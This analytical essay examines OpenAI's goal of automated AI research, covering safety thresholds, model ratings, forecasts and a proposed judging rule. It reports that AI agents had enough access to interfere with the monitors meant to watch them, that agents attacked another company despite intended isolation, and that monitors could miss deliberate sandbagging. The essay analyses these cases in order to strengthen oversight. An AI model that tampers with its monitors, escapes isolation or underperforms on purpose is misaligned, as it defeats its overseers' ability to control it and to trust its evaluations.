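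Whatever their motive, the agents had enough access to interfere with the system meant to monitor them. Such access is hard to avoid in AI research, because agents need to change settings and restart services to run experiments. The obvious remedy is to keep the monitor's settings on a system that agents can read but not change.

Two cases are too few to show how common this is. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and publishing them, but they don't show how many others it missed.

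### The argument for building smarter models anyway

Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Kahn objects that this argument is circular. The best reply is that the dangerous model and the defensive model can be different models with different owners. If criminals will soon have a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems, hospitals will be safer if someone has already used an equally good model to find and fix the weaknesses.

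In OpenAI's September tests, for example, experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and fixes, and passed the findings to the browser's developers.

This reply supports less than it seems to. Pachocki writes of "a narrow window to use the best available models" to secure critical systems, and those models already exist. OpenAI could spend six months fixing software with Astra without training a successor. Defenders need a much smarter model only if someone else will soon have one. A coordinated slowdown, which Pachocki also wants, would remove much of the reason for hurrying.

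The reply also depends on defenders being able to trust their own model. In July, OpenAI's own agents attacked another company, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. If monitoring gets weaker with each generation, a smarter defensive model may pose the same danger it was built to stop. Pachocki seems to accept this, since he writes that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument supports using today's models for defence as widely as possible much better than it supports training the next one at full speed.

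### How OpenAI defines dangerous self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides when AI that speeds up research becomes dangerous. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, as it does for hacking. It also covers biological and chemical weapons.

A model reaches High if it helps the company's researchers as much as if each of them had "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what they could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI would recognise this by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

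| | Research intern | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Which tasks the system can do | How much the model helps researchers | Whether AI can do the research itself, or how fast models improve |
| Standard | Well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | As useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | A superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 |
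| What OpenAI has to do | Nothing | Apply security controls of the High standard | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The High standard is closer to what Pachocki promised in 2025 than OpenAI's definition of a research intern is, because it requires the model to help researchers in practice. It is also harder to meet. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks could count as an intern on a lenient reading of the definition, but it would not be comparable to a capable engineer working beside every researcher.

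The agents' running time gives a rough idea of how far OpenAI was from High. A full-time assistant does one workday of work for each day the researcher works. In August, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, so on average they matched a full-time assistant if each agent hour, including wasted ones, replaced about 19 minutes of a mid-career engineer's time. At the November figure of 5.7, fewer than 11 minutes would be enough. That isn't a demanding average, but the definition covers *every* researcher, and a few heavy users account for much of the running time.

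High is also an odd threshold for a policy about control, because it requires only security controls, which mainly protect a model from theft. OpenAI says that by this stage it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical, but the policy doesn't require any particular amount.

The rules on hacking cover some of the gap, because a model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI explained in 2025 that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". The events of July 2026 fit that description fairly closely.

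### Whether the Critical threshold comes too late

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive, impossible to measure and left to OpenAI to judge. It contrasts OpenAI's fivefold standard with the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

The difference is large in practice. OpenAI gives the example of going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks. If that is a fifth of the normal time, the normal time is 20 weeks. A standard of twice the normal pace would apply when a generation took ten weeks, while OpenAI's would apply only when a generation took four weeks and that pace had lasted for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations of models would have passed before OpenAI had to act on this measure. By then, the newest model might be very different from the one the company's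 monitors were built for.

A superhuman research agent is supposed to trigger the threshold earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say how it would recognise one. The forum post makes a similar complaint about the pace measure, since OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or explain how to compare one with another. OpenAI could reduce the problem by naming a test and a score in advance.

The post's own proposal is to halt development when an independent body judges that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. This would be much easier to check, but the result would depend heavily on which tasks were used. In October, OpenAI's agents finished slightly less than half of their real two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and models generally do better on tidy benchmark problems than on everyday work. A threshold based on real work could therefore be reached much later than one based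 on a benchmark.

It is also unclear how long a halt would last, because development can resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The policy has the same rule for hacking, and OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after it paused part of the work on the model. OpenAI added substantial safeguards in that time, but the short pause suggests that "Critical" may not mean a long halt.

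The thresholds may change. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### How OpenAI rated the Astra models

OpenAI didn't rate GPT-6 Astra High for self-improvement in September. It used five tests, which it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol after some older ones became too easy or turned out to contain unsolvable problems:

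- finding and fixing real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving an existing model with further training, in five hours on one chip
- solving 72 machine-learning problems, many of them from public competitions

The debugging test is closest to the work of a research intern. It contains 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05% (32 of the 41), below the company's indicative threshold for High.

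A test of 41 problems can't measure a model's ability very precisely. Astra's score of 78% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so its true ability could have been above a threshold of 80% or 85%. A model can also score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's framework therefore requires either tests that overcome sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Nothing suggests that Astra sandbagged on the debugging test, but OpenAI had found that its monitors could miss sandbagging when it asked a model to do it.

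The High threshold is defined by a model's impact on researchers, but the tests, such as the debugging one, measure the model's capabilities. The trial suggested earlier, in which some teams work without agents, would measure that impact much more directly.

Three days after publishing that score, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. The two statements are consistent, because High requires more than the intern definition does. By OpenAI's own tests, its system could do some research tasks but did not yet help as much as giving every researcher an experienced engineer would.

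The rating changed ten weeks later. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold, making it the first model released outside the company to do so. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The card separates the tests behind the High rating from others it includes for information. The qualification "released outside the company" matters because OpenAI's researchers use models before the public does.

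OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models and had strengthened its internal security against human misuse and misaligned behaviour. It uses similar controls for its own staff and for customers. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting the High rating instead of dodging it, and calls the extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but he doesn't expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

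He also objects to OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He argues that as models get more capable and recognise tests more often, the same score means safety is falling behind. This inference is reasonable but hard to quantify. OpenAI's researchers were giving their agents longer tasks and less supervision, so a model that makes the same proportion of bad decisions can do more harm.

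### Letting outsiders check

OpenAI makes all of these ratings itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. According to the forum post, the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed an external evaluator for every tracked risk except self-improvement. The September card for GPT-6 Astra also lists no outside test of self-improvement, though SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's knowledge of biology and the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability.

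OpenAI's proposal for mandatory public tracking of RSI, which also appears in its frontier policy blueprint, would address part of the problem. A law could set the definitions, which a company can change when it reports voluntarily. When a company changes a measure, as OpenAI did with its success rates between September and November, the law could also require it to publish both versions for a while.

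Public tracking would still leave out much of what matters for oversight. A company could accurately report that its agents do half of its research without anyone learning how often its monitors miss misbehaviour. Pachocki wants to go further and turn policies like the Preparedness Framework into mandatory safety standards that a company must meet before continuing development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

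In mid-November, OpenAI took a voluntary step in that direction. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other outside organisations. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside neural networks. Goodfire's work is especially relevant if models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

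Each organisation agrees its scope with OpenAI and can publish its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. How much outsiders learn will depend on how OpenAI uses those rights. At Anthropic, METR could at least tell readers how much the company had withheld. Delays could matter as much as redactions, because a report delayed by three months could describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

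The assessors could do the most good by measuring what the monitors miss. They could check by hand a random sample of tasks that no monitor flagged. If 300 such tasks contained no serious misbehaviour, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but that could still mean up to 540 cases in 54,000 tasks. Checking 3,000 and again finding none would lower that limit to about 54, at ten times the effort. To measure how well the monitors catch rare events, the assessors would do better to plant known violations among ordinary tasks and count how many the monitors catch.

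### What to ask of the next disclosure

A reader who wants to know whether oversight is keeping up could ask six questions of the next report from OpenAI or any other laboratory:

- How much of the agents' work did monitors check, and could any agent change the monitors' settings?
- How many planted violations did the monitors miss, and was the test done on the newest model?
- How many alarms did staff receive, how many were real, and how long did it take to stop the agent?
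- Has the company changed its definitions or thresholds since its last report, and can readers still compare the results?
- What could outside assessors see, what did the company remove from their reports, and how long did it delay them?
- What result would have made the company stop, and did it choose that result before running the tests?

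## Scoring the deadline and judging the March 2028 target

OpenAI's 2025 goal was also a forecast, because Pachocki named a system and a month. To score a forecast fairly, people need to know beforehand what has to happen, by when, who will decide whether it did, and on what evidence.

OpenAI did best on the date. The deadline, "by September 2026", was clear, and the company announced the intern on the sixth of that month, with data from mid-August. Only the month was specific, although The Information called the statement a "very specific prediction" in 2025. OpenAI specified the length of the intern's tasks later, and by September 2026 its definition no longer required the intern to speed up research. In March, MIT Technology Review had described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern", but under the September definition the system works "under human direction". After the announcement,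 the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the system satisfied a milestone requiring it to be "autonomous". OpenAI's wording was too loose if a careful outsider still can't tell after the deadline whether the goal was met.

OpenAI did not say in advance who would judge whether it had met its goal, or on what evidence. As Gear Live points out, the company chose the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and then graded the result. That is a serious objection even if everyone involved was honest. Someone had to decide which tasks count as research, how to treat uncertain outcomes and how much help is too much. Each decision can be reasonable, but everyone who made them worked for a company that wanted to report success.

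OpenAI also gave no probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast from OpenAI would have scored 0.16 if the intern counts as a success and 0.36 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the choice of definition would decide whether OpenAI did better or worse than that.

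A company can also help its own forecast come true by assigning more staff and computing power to the work. Meeting the deadline is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can carry out a plan than that it can make accurate predictions.

### How much the announcement should change anyone's mind

The announcement is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much. The strict reading of the definition requires a system that finishes about nine in ten three-day tasks from a paragraph of instructions. The lenient reading requires one success, with a lot of help. Suppose OpenAI would announce success with probability 0.95 if its system met the strict reading, and 0.5 if it met only the lenient one. The announcement then favours the strict reading by

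0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9

to 1. Someone who had given the strict reading a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) should now have odds of 1.9 to 4, or about 32%. That is a modest change.

The result depends mostly on the 0.5, which is a guess. If OpenAI were so keen to meet its deadline that it would announce a lenient success with probability 0.9, the ratio would be barely above 1 and the announcement would be almost no evidence. An independent judge who wrongly passed such a system only 5% of the time would give a ratio of 19 to 1, enough to raise the same 20% to 83%.

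OpenAI's data are more informative than its verdict. Researchers stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, while the strict reading allows almost no help on tasks several times as long. If such data are ten times as likely when only the lenient reading is met as when the strict one is met too, the 32% probability that the strict reading is met falls to less than 5%.

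OpenAI still deserves credit for naming a date, a risk that companies never take when they promise great things "in the coming years". If September had passed in silence, the probabilities would have been 0.05 and 0.5, which is ten-to-one evidence against the strict reading. Sceptics could then have pointed to a public failure, which Altman had said in advance was possible.

The company also published unflattering figures, including the frequent interventions and, in November, a 25% success rate on code for running models. Naam's argument that influential forecasts of AI progress are far too fast depends on figures OpenAI released. He writes that OpenAI has set the standard for transparency and that Anthropic has released much less.

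### What outsiders predicted

Few outsiders seem to have forecast the intern itself. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, doesn't appear to have had a question about it, so the closest predictions are about other milestones.

On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, traders in the market *AI for AI 1* gave a 78% chance that AI would be able to do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering by the start of 2027. The market's sample tasks are easier than OpenAI's. They include turning a research paper into a rough program that runs, even with bugs, and trying different settings on an existing model. The market's creator warns that the verdict will be somewhat subjective.

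A second market, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, is much better worded because it copies the self-improvement thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But it relies on OpenAI to report when a model crosses them, so traders had to predict OpenAI's judgement as well as its technology.

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Lifland's median date was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland's 80% range was wide,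 from June 2027 to October 2070.

An Automated Coder is well beyond an intern, so the announcement contradicted none of these dates. The speed at which they moved is more telling. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, his median was about two years earlier than it had been roughly eight months before.

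The same group had at first predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace set by the scenario's quantitative predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

### Who has forecast AI well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most people had underestimated progress. The public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

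Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they had reached 94% by September. *AI 2027* forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

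"Almost everyone" is a bit strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

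The worst underestimates in Todd's comparison are mostly about mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answer. They are weaker evidence about research, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

The developments that company leaders predicted took between one and three times as long as they said. If the same held for the 18 months between OpenAI's announcement and its next deadline, the automated AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This estimate is crude because Todd's rule is about much shorter predictions, but OpenAI's date seems to be at the early end of a plausible range.

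### What the 2028 system has to do that an intern doesn't

An automated AI researcher has to choose most of its own experiments and decide when to drop them, whereas an intern can leave these decisions to someone else. In September OpenAI wrote that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated researcher, but none of its published figures measures how well agents make such decisions.

METR has tried to measure something close to it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

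The first result is directly relevant to the 2028 target, because writing evaluations is one of the steps OpenAI lists in its research process. Reinforcement learning may be slow to close the gap because it works best when software can score an attempt immediately, which is possible for a program that has to pass a test but not for a new research direction.

### Recent forecasts and what each one is about

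Several prominent forecasts fall near March 2028, but they concern different systems.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. By that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses that term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Few people can do AI research, so a system could meet Legg's standard and still fail OpenAI's.

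Lifland and colleagues now forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company with this AI would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human team with no AI. That is a much higher standard than OpenAI's, under which people still supervise the AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

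Cotra goes furthest. She writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, though she presents this as an implication of the trend rather than her own best guess.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A researcher that delivers larger projects under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Between late 2028 and late 2029 |
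| Legg | AI that can do the thinking people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | 2027, with no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Late 2027, if acceleration compounds |

If Lifland and colleagues are right, OpenAI's target is too cautious. But their forecast and Cotra's calculation both rely heavily on METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI also may not progress at Anthropic's pace.

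The report surprised the forecasters. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure they now infer from METR. They haven't settled on why the model was wrong. When they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure, the model's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028, so the March 2028 target falls between the two dates.

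Their condition about slowdowns may not hold either. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and another pause of a few months could make it miss the deadline.

### Why the success rates can't be extended to 2028

Extending OpenAI's own success rates in a straight line to March 2028 gives an impossible result for the shorter tasks. Lines through the March and October 2026 figures for unassisted success reach 102% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 88% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

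Extrapolating the odds of success, rather than the success rate, keeps the projection below 100%. On the longer tasks, the odds rose from 13:87 to 35:65, or about 3.6-fold in seven months. At that rate, success would reach 92% in March 2028. The same method also gives 92% for the shorter tasks. It is hard to believe that agents would do equally well on both, which shows how little can be inferred from two data points.

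Progress could easily be slower. The tasks that agents still fail may be difficult or even impossible. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents can handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at an 80% success rate, and that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the rapid growth in the length of benchmark tasks would slow that year or the next, because reinforcement learning would by then use a large share of computing power, leaving less room to scale up that training quickly.

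Progress could also be faster, because better agents may help build their successors. Recent forecasts based on trends have often been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Weeks later, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts felt much too conservative. METR's estimate was uncertain, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test the model.

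The largest uncertainty is how well success on tasks lasting hours will carry over to projects lasting a month. Doubling four to eight hours five times gives 128 to 256 hours, or roughly a month of work. Suppose agents reach 92% on four-to-eight-hour tasks by March 2028. If success falls by a quarter with each doubling, as it did between the two groups in October, agents would finish 22% of month-long projects. If it falls by only 5%, they would finish 71%. Nobody has published a measurement of this decline for tasks that long.

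OpenAI will very probably announce an automated AI researcher by about March 2028, since it can again choose the definition. The odds are closer to even that the system could finish most month-long projects from a general goal. Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough to make the date plausible, but the weakness in judgement and the chance of another pause are real reasons for doubt.

### A rule for deciding in 2028

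The bettors in a $1,000 bet on Manifold, *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, agreed on three judges in advance. The judges will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026 and decide, for each, whether someone gave an agent a single high-level goal and the agent did the rest. Traders put the chance of a yes at 11%.

The bet fixes the judges and the evidence, but a published paper may not show how much people helped, and a list of top papers leaves out the failures. A test of OpenAI's system could avoid both problems with a rule like this:

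1. OpenAI names one system by 31 March 2028 and doesn't change it during the test.
2. By the end of June 2027, five judges collect 100 projects that would each take a skilled researcher about a month. Each project states a goal, such as making a small model better at mathematics without more computing power, and leaves the method open. After OpenAI names its system, the judges draw 40 at random.
3. None of the judges works for or owns shares in an AI developer. OpenAI chooses one, a group of its critics chooses another, and those two choose the rest.
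4. For each project, people may write one page of instructions and spend up to two hours answering factual questions and approving access. They may not suggest a method or point out a mistake. They may stop the system at any time for safety, but a project they stop counts as a failure.
5. The system gets the computing power that a human team would get for the same project, and OpenAI publishes what it used.
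6. A project succeeds if the judges can reproduce the main result and a majority would accept the report from a skilled human researcher. A sound demonstration that an idea doesn't work counts as a success.
7. OpenAI meets its target if at least 28 of the 40 projects succeed. The judges publish every verdict, including the failures.

The pass mark is 70% because human projects fail too. A system with a true success rate of 50% would have less than a 1% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 80% would have about a 96% chance. A pass would therefore be evidence of more than 100 to 1 in favour of the better system, compared with 1.9 to 1 from OpenAI's announcement of its intern.

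Help is limited to two hours, just over 1% of a 160-hour project, because that is enough for supervision but too little for a person to do the hard part. Someone who thinks OpenAI's "much less" human direction allows a day of help could raise the limit, as long as they do so before the test.

The test would be expensive, and OpenAI might not want outsiders to see how its best system works. The projects could use small models and public data to protect OpenAI's secrets, although the results would be weaker evidence about research on the largest models. If OpenAI refuses to take part, the fair verdict is "not shown" rather than "failed". If it misses the date because it paused for safety, the judges should record a miss but give the reason, so that the company isn't pressured to skip the pause.
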